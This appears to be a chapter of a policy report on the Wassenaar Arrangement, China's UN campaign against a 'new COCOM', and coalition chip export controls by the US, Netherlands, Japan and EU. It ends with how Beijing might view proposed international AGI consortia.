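The American rules of 7 October 2022 went well beyond that list. They covered advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment. They also regulated end uses, so an item could need a licence because it was going to a supercomputer or an advanced chip factory in China, even if its technical properties alone would not have required one. The rules also covered certain activities of "U.S. persons", a term that includes American citizens and companies. A year later, the Commerce Department's export control bureau revised the package and added more companies to its Entity List, a blacklist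 of foreign buyers (BIS 2023).

The United States made these rules under its own regulations, and no Wassenaar plenary adopted them. It said they were meant to keep China from acquiring technology that could strengthen its armed forces. According to SIPRI (2024), American officials also pointed to China's policy of "military–civil fusion", which is meant to help the armed forces benefit from civilian industry. On this argument, any export to China could reach its defence industry, because the military may end up with what a civilian factory buys. This is a serious security argument, but it gives more weight to the destination than to the item. SIPRI adds that American officials also spoke of a different aim, which was to use export controls and subsidies to stay ahead in key technologies.

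Companies outside the United States also made chip-making equipment, so the controls would have been less effective if those companies had kept selling to China. The United States spent months trying to get Japan and the Netherlands to adopt similar restrictions, the South China Morning Post reported. Japan put 23 types of chip-making equipment under its own licensing rules in July 2023.

The Dutch documents show Wassenaar's role most clearly. In a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023, the Dutch government said that it preferred multilateral chip controls because they would be most effective, and that it would submit proposals to Wassenaar. It also reminded parliament that the Arrangement decides by consensus and keeps its discussions confidential. According to Export Compliance Daily (2023), the Dutch planned to make the same case in the EU while they prepared their own rules. The likely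 reason for not waiting for Wassenaar, according to a law firm's analysis on JD Supra, was that Russia would probably veto any change to the control list that affected China.

The Netherlands therefore wrote a national list, which EU law allows for reasons of public security or human rights, as the law firm Kneppelhout explains. From 1 September 2023, exporters needed a Dutch licence for several kinds of advanced equipment. The best known were ASML's most advanced immersion lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and are a generation older than the EUV machine. ASML had kept selling its older equipment to China after the EUV sale stalled.

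The order named no country, and the Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) calls it "country-neutral", like the rest of Dutch export control policy. But Chinese buyers soon felt its effects. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) says the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for two immersion models, which affected a small number of customers in China. Schoof later said that the Netherlands and the United States "are aligned" on China policy. The order's neutral wording is therefore no better evidence of the Dutch government's intent than Wassenaar's own pledge is of its members' intent.

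Later changes brought the Dutch rules closer to the American ones. In September 2024 the Netherlands took over licensing for ASML's entire range of DUV immersion machines, which it had previously shared with Washington, according to *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules* (van Gerven, 2024). China's commerce ministry said it was dissatisfied, but it criticized the United States more sharply, accusing it of coercing other countries to maintain "global hegemony". From April 2025 the Dutch licensing requirement also covered some measuring and inspection equipment, according to the Dutch government's *Klever* (2025).

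The American, Japanese and Dutch measures were coalition controls, meaning matching controls that like-minded states adopt without the consensus of a whole regime. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, calls controls that such states coordinate outside or alongside the regimes "plurilateral" (Wolf, in *Kevin Wolf Testimony*). All three governments belong to Wassenaar, so their measures are easy to mistake for Wassenaar controls.

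### What China told the United Nations

China set out its objections before the American rules of October 2022. The government's white paper on export controls, published in December 2021, begins by calling such controls "a standard international practice" and describes China's own export control law at length. It objects to the abuse of export controls, saying that no country should impose discriminatory restrictions without good reason, apply double standards on non-proliferation, or use multilateral export control mechanisms to exclude others. It also calls for developing countries to have a larger say and for the United Nations to take the lead in balancing non-proliferation against peaceful uses.

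"Peaceful uses" is the claimed right of all states to obtain technology for civilian purposes. The white paper derives it from UN resolutions and the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. All three treaties recognise a right to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, but SIPRI points out that none of them obliges a country to hand technology over and that all set conditions the importing country must first meet. A Chinese factory that wants a lithography machine can appeal to the principle, but the treaties deal with nuclear, biological and chemical technology and have no clause about lithography.

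The white paper does not mention CoCom, but a Chinese document issued four months later does. The General Assembly had asked governments for their views on peaceful uses, and in April 2022 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs responded with *China's Views and Recommendations on Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (2022).

The submission says that Wassenaar, the NSG, the MTCR and the Australia Group "play important roles" in non-proliferation, and that many countries, including China, value and draw on their best practices and control lists. China offers dialogue with the three regimes it does not belong to, "in the spirit of equality and mutual benefit". The submission also repeats each regime's own statement of its limits, which for Wassenaar is the founding pledge not to target any state or impede genuine civilian trade.

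The accusations are against "certain countries", which the submission does not name. It says that out of a "Cold War mentality" they treat science as a battlefield between democracy and autocracy, and it lists what they do:

- They use "catch-all" rules, which cover items that are on no control list, to obstruct ordinary trade.
- They draw up blacklists, impose unilateral sanctions and apply their own laws abroad.
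- They restrict transfers to particular countries in fields such as semiconductors, artificial intelligence and biomedicine.
- They obstruct academic exchanges through background checks and visa refusals.
- They keep developing countries out of rule-making on new technologies.
- They work to turn the existing regimes into a "new COCOM", and form "small cliques" with allies to make their own unilateral policies multilateral.

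China calls itself a victim of these practices, saying that some countries put political pressure on others to stop companies from exporting high-tech products to China. The submission gives no example, but the description closely fits the case of the EUV machine. The submission came six months before the chip rules of October 2022, so it cannot have been a response to them or to the Dutch and Japanese measures of 2023. Those measures later gave China better evidence for its accusation.

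China also complained in the submission that the regimes themselves were still not inclusive or transparent enough, despite their efforts to reach out. It argued that controls affect every country's interests, so exporters, importers and users should all help settle these questions, rather than leaving the members to decide alone. This continues the argument that Sha Zukang made about the Australia Group in 2000. China warned that efforts to build a "new COCOM" would make the regimes' problems worse, and asked their other members to "remain on high alert".

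China proposed that the export control regimes admit all "interested and eligible countries", explain to the General Assembly why they tighten particular controls, and ask non-members for their views. It also proposed that the United Nations explore a universal and non-discriminatory regime, which governments would negotiate under the General Assembly. This regime would provide a forum for regular dialogue, run a voluntary fund for cooperation on peaceful uses, and host discussions on export control rules and lists that would apply to everyone. To prepare for this, China suggested yearly meetings of a General Assembly committee, a high-level conference every two years, and either a group of government experts or a working group open to all states.

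The submission does not explain how all UN members would agree on a list when Wassenaar's 42 members often cannot. It does not propose abolishing the existing regimes, and one of its principles is that every state has a sovereign right to control its exports. China also uses that right and was building up its own controls.

### Three resolutions on peaceful uses

China pursued its case mainly through a General Assembly resolution, "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security". The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security, adopted the first version on 3 November 2021. *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 27 co-sponsors, including China, Pakistan, Cuba, Ethiopia and one Wassenaar member, Russia. Brockmann, in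 *The multilateral export control regimes*, calls the adoption narrow. The full Assembly adopted the resolution in December and passed new versions in 2022 and 2024.

General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so none of the three obliged a Wassenaar member to change its controls. The first urged states not to maintain restrictions incompatible with their obligations. It also asked the secretary-general to collect views, and China made its submission in response. The resolution refers to "non-proliferation control arrangements" without naming Wassenaar or any other regime. According to SIPRI, many governments still took the resolutions as criticism of the four regimes and a threat to their future.

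| Year | Votes in favour | On restrictions | On the regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78 | Undue restrictions on exports to developing countries "persist" | Should be "open to participation by all States" |
| 2022 | 94 | Undue restrictions "persist" | Should be open to participation by all states |
| 2024 | 105 | Undue restrictions are "increasing" and include unlawful "unilateral coercive measures" | Should be "inclusive, in line with their respective mandates" |

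The 2024 text is harsher about restrictions but milder about the regimes. The earlier demand that the regimes open to all states was awkward for China because, read literally, it would have let India into the NSG. The phrase "in line with their respective mandates" leaves a regime free to set conditions, as does the word "eligible" in China's April 2022 submission. China may have softened the wording to win votes, to protect its position in the NSG, or both. China explained only that it took all parties' comments and suggestions into account.

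That explanation is in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses”*, which China published in October 2024 to win support for the new text. In the paper, China also argues that the right to peaceful uses follows from every state's right to development and is not a by-product of non-proliferation obligations. An argument based on development could cover a chip factory as easily as a reactor, while one based on the weapons treaties could not. But it is also more open to dispute, because it rests on political declarations by developing countries rather than on a treaty clause about exports.

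Fifteen countries that had not supported the 2022 resolution voted for the 2024 one, while four earlier supporters abstained or did not vote. The most notable new supporter was Brazil, which had abstained in 2022 and had just chaired both the NSG and the MTCR. Argentina, a member of all four regimes, moved from abstaining to voting against. Two Wassenaar members, Russia and South Africa, supported all three resolutions, while India and Mexico abstained each time.

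The growing majority shows that China's language appeals to many developing countries, but they did not all vote for it because of Wassenaar. SIPRI thinks their grievances are perhaps more about national export controls and American and European sanctions than about the regimes. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, had complained about undue restrictions since the 1990s, long before anyone restricted China's access to EUV machines.

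### How the United States, the EU and Britain replied

The United Nations' *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022) contains the replies to the first resolution. The United States rejected the idea that governments must balance non-proliferation against peaceful uses. It argued that controls expand access to technology because suppliers sell sensitive goods more readily when they trust the buyer not to divert them. It said that export controls apply to 1 percent or less of world trade and that it had refused only a single-digit percentage of licence applications over the decades. It concluded that China wanted "to address a problem that does not exist".

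In its reply, the United States also argued that if a new universal body approved licences, other countries' judgement would replace each government's own, and states would find it harder to impose controls unilaterally for their own security. China had proposed only that its universal regime host talks on common rules and lists, not that it approve licences. But Washington's worry about its freedom to act alone was real, and five months later it used that freedom to impose the chip controls.

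The European Union called the claim of undue restrictions "not based on facts". In 2019, controlled goods worth more than €50 billion made up 2.2 percent of its exports to the rest of the world. Its members refused 603 exports, worth 0.02 percent of the total. The EU described the regimes as open to any country that meets objective criteria, and argued that attacking their legitimacy would not make governments more willing to export sensitive goods.

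By the EU's figures, refusals came to only about 1 percent of controlled trade by value. But the figures cover all destinations together, with no separate figure for China, and they leave out sales that companies never tried to make because they expected a refusal. They probably also leave out the EUV machine, the most important European case of that year, because the licence lapsed and the new application was still pending the following January.

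In its 2024 working paper, China answered the American percentages without naming the United States. It said that the 1 percent of trade under control consists of the most advanced equipment and technology, which poorer countries need to catch up. It added that most of the refused applications come from developing countries, but gave no figures. The first point is a good one, because a small share of trade can matter a great deal to an industry that depends on it. SMIC, for example, could not buy an equivalent of the EUV machine from anyone else. The second point may be true, but refusals would also fall mostly on developing countries if officials judged applications only on the risk of diversion, and the paper does not rule that out.

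Britain's response to the resolution was more political. It noted that a majority of countries had voted against the 2021 text or abstained, and said that after Russia's invasion of Ukraine the world should be strengthening non-proliferation arrangements. It counted Wassenaar among the key parts of the system. It argued that weakening the checks on technology transfer would make conflict more likely, which would also harm development. Britain also quoted its own 2021 defence and foreign policy review, in which it expected science and technology to become "an arena of intensifying systemic competition", a prediction China could have cited as evidence for its own case.

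Australia, which chairs the Australia Group, objected on practical grounds to opening the regimes to everyone. Members exchange sensitive information about buyers and smuggling methods, and they would share less of it if states seeking weapons could take part. Licensing officials would then know less about each buyer and refuse more sales to be safe. The argument is plausible and also applies to Wassenaar's confidential notices. It does not apply to China's narrower request that members explain publicly why they tighten a control, which they could do without revealing intelligence.

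The United States assured the General Assembly that Wassenaar's policies "are not directed against any State or group of States". China had quoted the same pledge a month earlier, in a submission arguing that some members were failing to meet it. The United States also said in its reply that national export controls keep technology from buyers who would use it for "authoritarian objectives", such as surveillance with AI. Denying technology to such buyers is a legitimate aim for a national policy, but it goes beyond Wassenaar's founding purpose of preventing destabilising accumulations of arms, and it gives some support to China's claim that ideology has entered export control.

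### Whether the charge is against Wassenaar

In its official documents, China directs the "new COCOM" charge at some of Wassenaar's members. Its April 2022 submission accuses certain countries of trying to remodel the regimes and asks the other members to resist, which makes sense only if the remodelling is incomplete. The 2024 working paper says that the resolution's purposes are "completely consistent" with those of the existing regimes, and that dialogue at the UN could improve the regimes' legitimacy. It also narrows the accusation from "certain countries" to "a certain country", which it says has openly expressed an intention to rebuild CoCom, though it does not quote the statement. This country must be the United States, because the paper uses the same phrase for the country whose trade and licensing figures it disputes.

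China's other complaint, about inclusiveness and transparency, applies to Wassenaar itself and would still apply if Washington stopped pressing its allies. Like Sha's complaint about unequal rights, it does not depend on any hostility towards China.

The record from 2018 to 2023 supports part of the "new COCOM" charge. The United States pressed the Netherlands to withhold a machine from a Chinese company and persuaded allies to adopt controls that matched its own, but it did not do this through Wassenaar. The Dutch intended to propose their controls to the Arrangement but put them into national law without waiting for its consent. Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia was a member, so the regime was poorly suited to restricting China. The submission's phrase about "small cliques" with allies describes the events of 2023 better than its claim about transformed regimes does.

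The coalition also lacked CoCom's main powers. No member could veto another's licence, and the Dutch order did not name China as a forbidden destination. Washington's influence came from diplomacy and from the reach of its own regulations, which already covered some of ASML's machines. The difference from CoCom may not have mattered much to a Chinese chipmaker waiting for equipment, but it did matter to Chinese diplomats, who kept offering to talk to Wassenaar even while they accused Washington of rebuilding CoCom.

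## Controls agreed outside the consensus, from 2024

In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan each put chip controls into national law. From 2024 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement began to coordinate such controls in larger groups, still without a decision by the whole membership. They usually gave Russia, not China, as the reason.

### Russia's objections

Russia stayed in Wassenaar, the NSG and the MTCR after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and could still block decisions in all three. Brockmann and Lauriane Héau write in SIPRI's survey of the regimes in 2023 that Russia reportedly blocked American proposals to control certain quantum technologies. They cite a public talk by Alan Estevez, then the American official in charge of export controls. They also find that Russia prevented the regimes from agreeing on matters as basic as who should chair them next.

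Wassenaar keeps its discussions confidential, so most accounts of Russia's conduct come from governments that oppose it or from law firms that advise exporters. Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025) says that Russia has consistently vetoed additions to the Wassenaar list since 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) makes the milder claim that the regimes adopted few changes in 2024 because Russia's behaviour made agreement difficult. The Commission's account fits the record better. In November 2023, for example, members agreed on new controls for equipment used to make certain electronic components. Russia seems to have objected to particular proposals, including some on the newest technologies, and let others through.

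Chinese buyers benefited from these objections, but Russia had its own reason to make them. EU sanctions forbid the sale to Russia of anything in Annex I, the common European control list (National Law Review, 2026). If Russia had approved a Wassenaar entry on quantum computers, the EU would have copied it into Annex I, and the sanctions would then have barred their sale to Russia.

### From national lists to a European one

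The United States acted first on a large scale. In September 2024, without a Wassenaar decision, the Commerce Department introduced licence requirements for quantum computers, some chip-making equipment and other advanced technologies. The rule applied to exports worldwide, but it made an exception for countries that the department judged to have adopted equivalent controls, which reduced American paperwork for companies in those countries.

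Several European governments had been writing national control lists. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* (2025) names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden, and warns that their lists may differ in wording, legal form and coverage. In a January 2024 white paper, the European Commission proposed moving items on such lists into the common EU list.

EU law allows the Commission to add an item to Annex I only if the member states have committed themselves to control it, either as members of a regime or under a treaty, and Wassenaar had not adopted the items in question. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission considered that its powers covered commitments states had made as Wassenaar members, even for items that Wassenaar had not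 yet listed. This is a very broad reading of a Wassenaar commitment, and one of the 27 states, Cyprus, does not belong to the Arrangement.

The new list took effect on 15 November 2025. Its additional entries are numbered in a separate "500 series". Entry 4A506 covers quantum computers, and others cover advanced chips, lithography and etching equipment, and cooling systems for quantum devices. Hogan Lovells reports that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, presented the change as a significant shift away from reliance on international consensus.

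The member states reported a second set of commitments on 15 April 2026, and the list that took effect on 20 November 2026 includes them. It adds more chips and several kinds of equipment used alongside EUV lithography machines: tools that coat wafers with light-sensitive material, inspect the masks that carry the circuit pattern, and deposit the masks' reflective layers. The EU already required a licence to export the EUV machine itself, so the new entries probably matter most to a country trying to develop EUV production without ASML.

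Other governments are adopting similar controls. Norway, which is outside the EU, is expected to copy the EU's 2026 list, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026). South Korea added advanced computing chips and chip-making equipment to its own list from 1 September 2026. Yulchon's *Korea’s Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026) attributes these additions to updates adopted by the four regimes. That may be true of some, but the EU's comparable entries came from outside the regimes, so Korea's may have too.

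### Which chips the 2026 list covers

The EU's chip entries use two measures, Total Processing Performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP measures peak computing power. Under the American chip rules, it is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres, counting only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the type used in advanced chips.

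The 2025 list covered chips with a TPP of at least 6,000. The 2026 list also covers chips with a TPP from 1,600 up to 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92 and they are designed for data centres.

Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes the chip can skip some of the zeros in its data, but the American formula does not count this shortcut.) Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, far above 6,000, so the H100 has needed a licence since the 2025 list.

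Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market, keeping its performance within the American limits of the time. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368. That is within the new band, so whether the chip is covered depends on its density. The H20 uses the same silicon as the H100, with an area of about 814 square millimetres. Its density is therefore 2,368 divided by 814, or 2.9, which is too low for the chip to be covered. It would be covered if Nvidia got the same performance from 400 square millimetres or less.

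A third Nvidia chip, the L4, has less computing power than the H20 but is covered, because its silicon is much smaller.

| Nvidia chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Silicon area (mm²) | Performance density | Covered by the 2026 EU list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Yes, TPP of at least 6,000 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | No |
| L4 | 242 | 1,936 | 294 | 6.6 | Yes, TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92 |

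The density test makes sense if the worry is that a buyer could combine many small, efficient chips to do the work of a few large ones. But neither TPP nor density measures memory. The H20 has more memory than the original H100 and is good at running trained AI models.

### Where China enters

None of these entries names China. A dealer in Rotterdam can generally send an H100 to Tokyo under the standing permission EU001, which does not exclude any of the EU-only entries, according to the National Law Review. The dealer needs an individual licence to send the same chip to Shanghai. The dealer needs no licence under this entry to send an H20 there, but would still have to check the rules on military end uses.

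European companies do not make Nvidia's chips, so the chip entry mostly affects resale and any European designs that reach the thresholds. The entries on chip-making equipment probably matter more to Chinese buyers, since Europe is a major supplier of that equipment.

The EU appears to have taken some of its thresholds from the American rules of October 2023, which the United States openly directed at China's military modernisation. Both sets of rules use the pair 1,600 and 5.92, and two governments are unlikely to have arrived at 5.92 independently. Their main thresholds differ, with a TPP of 4,800 in the American rules and 6,000 in the European ones.

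By 2026, however, American policy was loosening. The Business Times' *Beijing’s export controls come of age*, a Reuters report, says that Washington eased some restrictions on advanced AI chips after China's limits on rare earths threatened supply chains. The number of China-related names that the United States added to its Entity List fell from a record 257 in 2024 to 131 in 2025. The Dutch had once acted under heavy American pressure, but the EU extended its chip controls while Washington was easing some of its own, so the 2026 list is harder to explain as obedience to Washington.

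### One regulation, two directions

The EU list of November 2026 includes both changes that all Wassenaar members agreed on and changes that only some of them wanted. The Wassenaar changes mostly loosened controls. Members raised the limits for industrial lasers and the energy density at which rechargeable battery cells need a licence, the latter from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram. They also dropped the entries on underwater lights and vision systems, which they no longer considered militarily significant. Chinese car makers and shipyards gain from several of these changes. The EU-only additions mostly tightened controls and chiefly covered data-centre chips and chipmaking equipment, the fields in which China had complained of exclusion.

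This supports the view that China's charge of a "new COCOM" is truer of some members than of the regime. Brockmann and Héau similarly conclude that the United States set up small-group controls outside the regimes to advance its policy towards China. They also describe calls, mainly from American officials and commentators, to replace or supplement Wassenaar with a new regime, citing among other documents a congressional committee's "strategy to win America's economic competition with the Chinese Communist Party". They note that such critics tended to talk about geopolitical rivalry and national security rather than international stability, Wassenaar's stated purpose.

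The evidence that the EU meant to target China is weaker. In its memorandum of September 2025, the EU blames Russia for the regimes' difficulties and does not mention China. Its stated aim was to have the same public controls in all 27 countries at once, and seven differing national lists were a real problem for exporters. A government with no particular quarrel with China would also be concerned about some of the new items, such as quantum computers. The burden on Chinese buyers was foreseeable, but that does not show that the EU intended it.

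European officials use Wassenaar's name when they describe the new controls, which is one reason it is harder to clear the regime of all responsibility for them. The preface to the European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025) says that the list implements "internationally agreed dual-use controls", including Wassenaar's, and the list contains the 500 series. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) says that states undertook the additional commitments "as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". A Chinese official who blamed Wassenaar for the new chip controls would be wrong about how they were agreed, but could quote the Commission in support.

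Wassenaar's restraint owes a lot to the consensus rule. The United States and the EU countries would probably have adopted these entries through Wassenaar if a majority vote had been enough. China can therefore take some comfort from the consensus rule, but much less from what most members want.

### China's criticism and its own controls

In November 2025, the month the first of the new EU lists took effect, China published a white paper on arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation. According to SIPRI, the paper repeats China's complaints that other governments stretch the concept of national security and use export controls as a geopolitical tool. It also stresses China's active role in building the international non-proliferation and export control system. China's 2022 submission to the UN combined criticism and cooperation in the same way. The complaint about national security is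 broad enough to cover the EU's new entries.

China has built up its own controls. Maletta and Su, in SIPRI's April 2026 analysis, find that many outside observers see a disconnect between what China asks of others and what it does. China now claims authority over foreign companies that re-export Chinese dual-use items, a US practice it had strongly criticised. Some of its controls also name target countries, which the EU lists do not. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and in January 2026 it banned exports of all dual-use items to military users in Japan. Reuters counted 29 new or expanded Chinese measures between October 2020 and February 2026, compared with six from 2015 to 2020. European importers complain of long waits and of officials who ask for photographs of their production lines. A draft published in October 2026 would add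 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI, including large models and agents, according to Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026).

Chinese officials do not accept that this is inconsistent. They say the controls protect national security and meet non-proliferation obligations, and the commerce ministry said the measures against Japan were meant to curb its "remilitarization" and stop it from acquiring nuclear weapons. They also say that restricting critical minerals keeps them out of foreign weapons that could threaten China. Li Xing, a professor at a think tank in Guangzhou, told Reuters that China had learned from the West, above all from the United States, to use rare earths as leverage. Retaliation does explain much of the timing. China suspended its broadest controls on rare earths for a year after Presidents Trump and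 Xi reached a deal in 2025, so it was evidently using them to bargain. But China's security argument is the same one that Washington makes about chips, that a foreign army may end up with what a civilian company buys. It is hard for China to defend its own controls on that ground while condemning the American ones for relying on it.

### The anniversary debate

The Wassenaar Arrangement turned 30 in 2026. In June the South China Morning Post asked whether China would join it or "kill" it. The newspaper reported that China's advances could make the control lists less and less relevant if members left the country out, but that admitting it would give Beijing a political victory that the United States and Japan might strongly oppose.

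The argument about relevance has some basis in Wassenaar's rules. When members decide whether to list an item, they consider whether buyers can get it from countries outside the Arrangement. A control on something that Chinese factories sell freely would cost members business without keeping the item from anyone. This may be happening with lasers and batteries, which China makes in large quantities. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's statement on its December 2025 plenary, members took market trends into account in updating the lists, but the statement does not mention China. The argument does not extend to EUV lithography machines, which China still wants to buy but cannot.

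The lists also remain useful as a model despite China's progress. György Molnár, the head of Wassenaar's secretariat, called them "not only a global standard but a public good" at an arms trade conference in August. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026) adds that the Arrangement holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries outside it. He was speaking for the organisation and had every reason to praise its work, but non-members, including China, still use the lists for their own controls.

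The greater threat to the lists may come from the members. If governments agree on controls for quantum computers and advanced chips elsewhere, Wassenaar will be left with older technologies and uncontroversial updates. The practice could also spread. At a workshop in Canberra in September, Australian officials and experts discussed how using export controls against rivals was affecting the regimes' legitimacy, and what like-minded states could do to preserve it (SIPRI 2026).

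Nothing in the public record suggests that Chinese membership is close. The plenary of 3 and 4 December 2025 reviewed "current membership applications" without naming the applicants, but China was probably not among them, given the Vienna diplomat's denial six months later. South Korea took over the chair of the plenary in January 2026. The Netherlands, which had imposed national chip controls outside the Arrangement, continued to chair the group of experts that reviews the lists. The members planned to mark the anniversary at their December 2026 plenary.

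Membership would also be worth less to China now than it would have been in 2004. As a member, China could block new entries on the control lists, as Russia has done. But Russia's objections led other members to adopt the controls of 2025 and 2026 outside the arrangement's consensus, where Russia had no vote. A Chinese veto on chip controls would probably have the same result.

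## Which regime an AGI consortium would resemble to Beijing

Writers on AI governance have proposed that several governments jointly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Beijing might see such a consortium as resembling the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), an export control regime it joined, or the Wassenaar Arrangement, one it did not. Chinese officials have not publicly drawn either comparison, so this section infers Beijing's likely view from China's past conduct and its reactions to existing AI groupings.

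### Closed, open-entry and joint projects

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose an institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce this through a moratorium on all other advanced AI development, though work on narrow AI could continue. Members would share the benefits equitably among themselves. The paper does not address whether such a moratorium is politically feasible or what laws would enforce it.

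*Taking control* (2023) describes the same institution in more detail. MAGIC would hire researchers from around the world, but they would need security clearances and would work in closed facilities on an isolated network. A global cap on computing power would prevent others from getting ahead while MAGIC's researchers worked out how to control powerful systems.

Writers often compare an international AGI project to the Manhattan Project or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that Intelsat is a better model because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce, not for weapons or science. Governments founded Intelsat in the 1960s to own a global system of communications satellites.

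Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* turns this model into a proposal with draft treaty text. Its author thinks most of the gains would come from two features, a monopoly on AGI development and limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found the project and vote in proportion to their equity, with the United States holding 52 percent. They would ban frontier training outside the project and share control of the computing power and the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The author also wants to give countries outside the project reasons to cooperate, but is not confident about every detail of the proposal.

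These proposals allow for at least three designs, which differ in what they offer China:

- In a closed project, the United States and its allies develop AGI together and deny advanced chips and model weights to outsiders.
- In an open-entry project, the same founders publish conditions on which other countries, including China, can join later.
- In a joint project, China is a founder. The founders may share a laboratory, or they may keep their own laboratories and agree to restrain them, for example with a cap on computing power.

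MAGIC would be a closed project if only American allies signed up and a joint project if China did too. Forethought's proposal would initially exclude China because it is not a democracy, but Intelsat also began with a small group and later admitted many more countries.

### China's reaction to Pax Silica

Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on the supply chains behind AI, is the nearest thing to a closed project today. The United States launched it in Washington in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Australia, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD had guest status. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), described the founding declaration as non-binding. The American government called the coalition "a positive-sum partnership" that was "not about isolating others",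 according to IBTimes UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China*. Wassenaar's founding text contains a similar pledge.

China's first response was mild. A foreign ministry spokesman said all parties should follow the principles of the market economy and fair competition and keep supply chains stable (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on December 12, 2025*, 2025). Twelve days later the Taiwan Affairs Office, which handles Beijing's relations with Taiwan, objected more sharply. Its spokesman said China opposed the United States giving a platform to supporters of Taiwan independence, according to Taiwan Security Monitor's *Taiwan Affairs Office*. In February 2026 the foreign ministry condemned "small circles" in response to a separate American grouping on critical minerals (Xinhua, *China slams "small circles" rules disrupting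 int'l economic, trade order*, 2026).

Scholars at Chinese state think tanks went further. In *环球圆桌对话*, a round table in the newspaper Global Times, Li, Zhang and Liu (2026) described an American attempt to draw a "silicon curtain" across the world. Li Zheng argued that China was clearly the main target, although Washington had not said so. In his view, the United States had earlier tried to block China in a few critical technologies, but was now using Pax Silica to try to reorganise everything around them, from minerals and energy to data centres and investment rules. He thought China could then have to pay more to take part in other people's systems, even if nobody refused to sell it a particular product. He expected Pax Silica's members to gradually write American export controls into their own law.

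Liu Weidong doubted that the curtain would hold, because the American and Chinese economies are much more entangled than the American and Soviet ones were. Zhang Weiwei wrote that China was already replacing foreign chip-making equipment, and put the domestic share at 45 percent in 2025. None of the three speaks for the government, but the foreign ministry makes the same complaint about small circles.

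Pax Silica went further on 15 November 2026, when the United States and nine partners (Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain) signed a declaration in San Francisco. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text. The signatories agreed that protecting sensitive technologies, including software, materials and knowledge, is "a shared endeavor", and resolved to set up working groups, including one on AI security.

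The declaration does not mention China. According to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026), it defines a technology as sensitive if "hostile actors" could gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage from it, or undue economic leverage over the signatories. The same day, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop companies based in China and other countries of concern from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. The next day, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and said countries should not draw ideological lines or form "exclusive groupings".

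China treats Pax Silica less favourably than it treats Wassenaar. Even in its 2022 complaint to the United Nations about a "new COCOM", it offered to talk to Wassenaar and the other regimes it had not joined. Neither of the foreign ministry's comments on Pax Silica included such an offer. A closed AGI consortium would probably provoke a stronger reaction than Pax Silica, which is a much looser group whose members do not train models together or promise to stop others from doing so.

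That reaction might not end cooperation with the project's leading member. When reporters asked Mao whether China would raise the declaration when Presidents Xi and Trump met, she said only that the two sides were in communication about the meeting, which took place three days later.

### The organisation China founded

China has set up its own AI organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Besides China, the founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. WAICO will be based in Shanghai and promote international cooperation on AI and its governance. Its stated aims do not include jointly developing a model or controlling exports.

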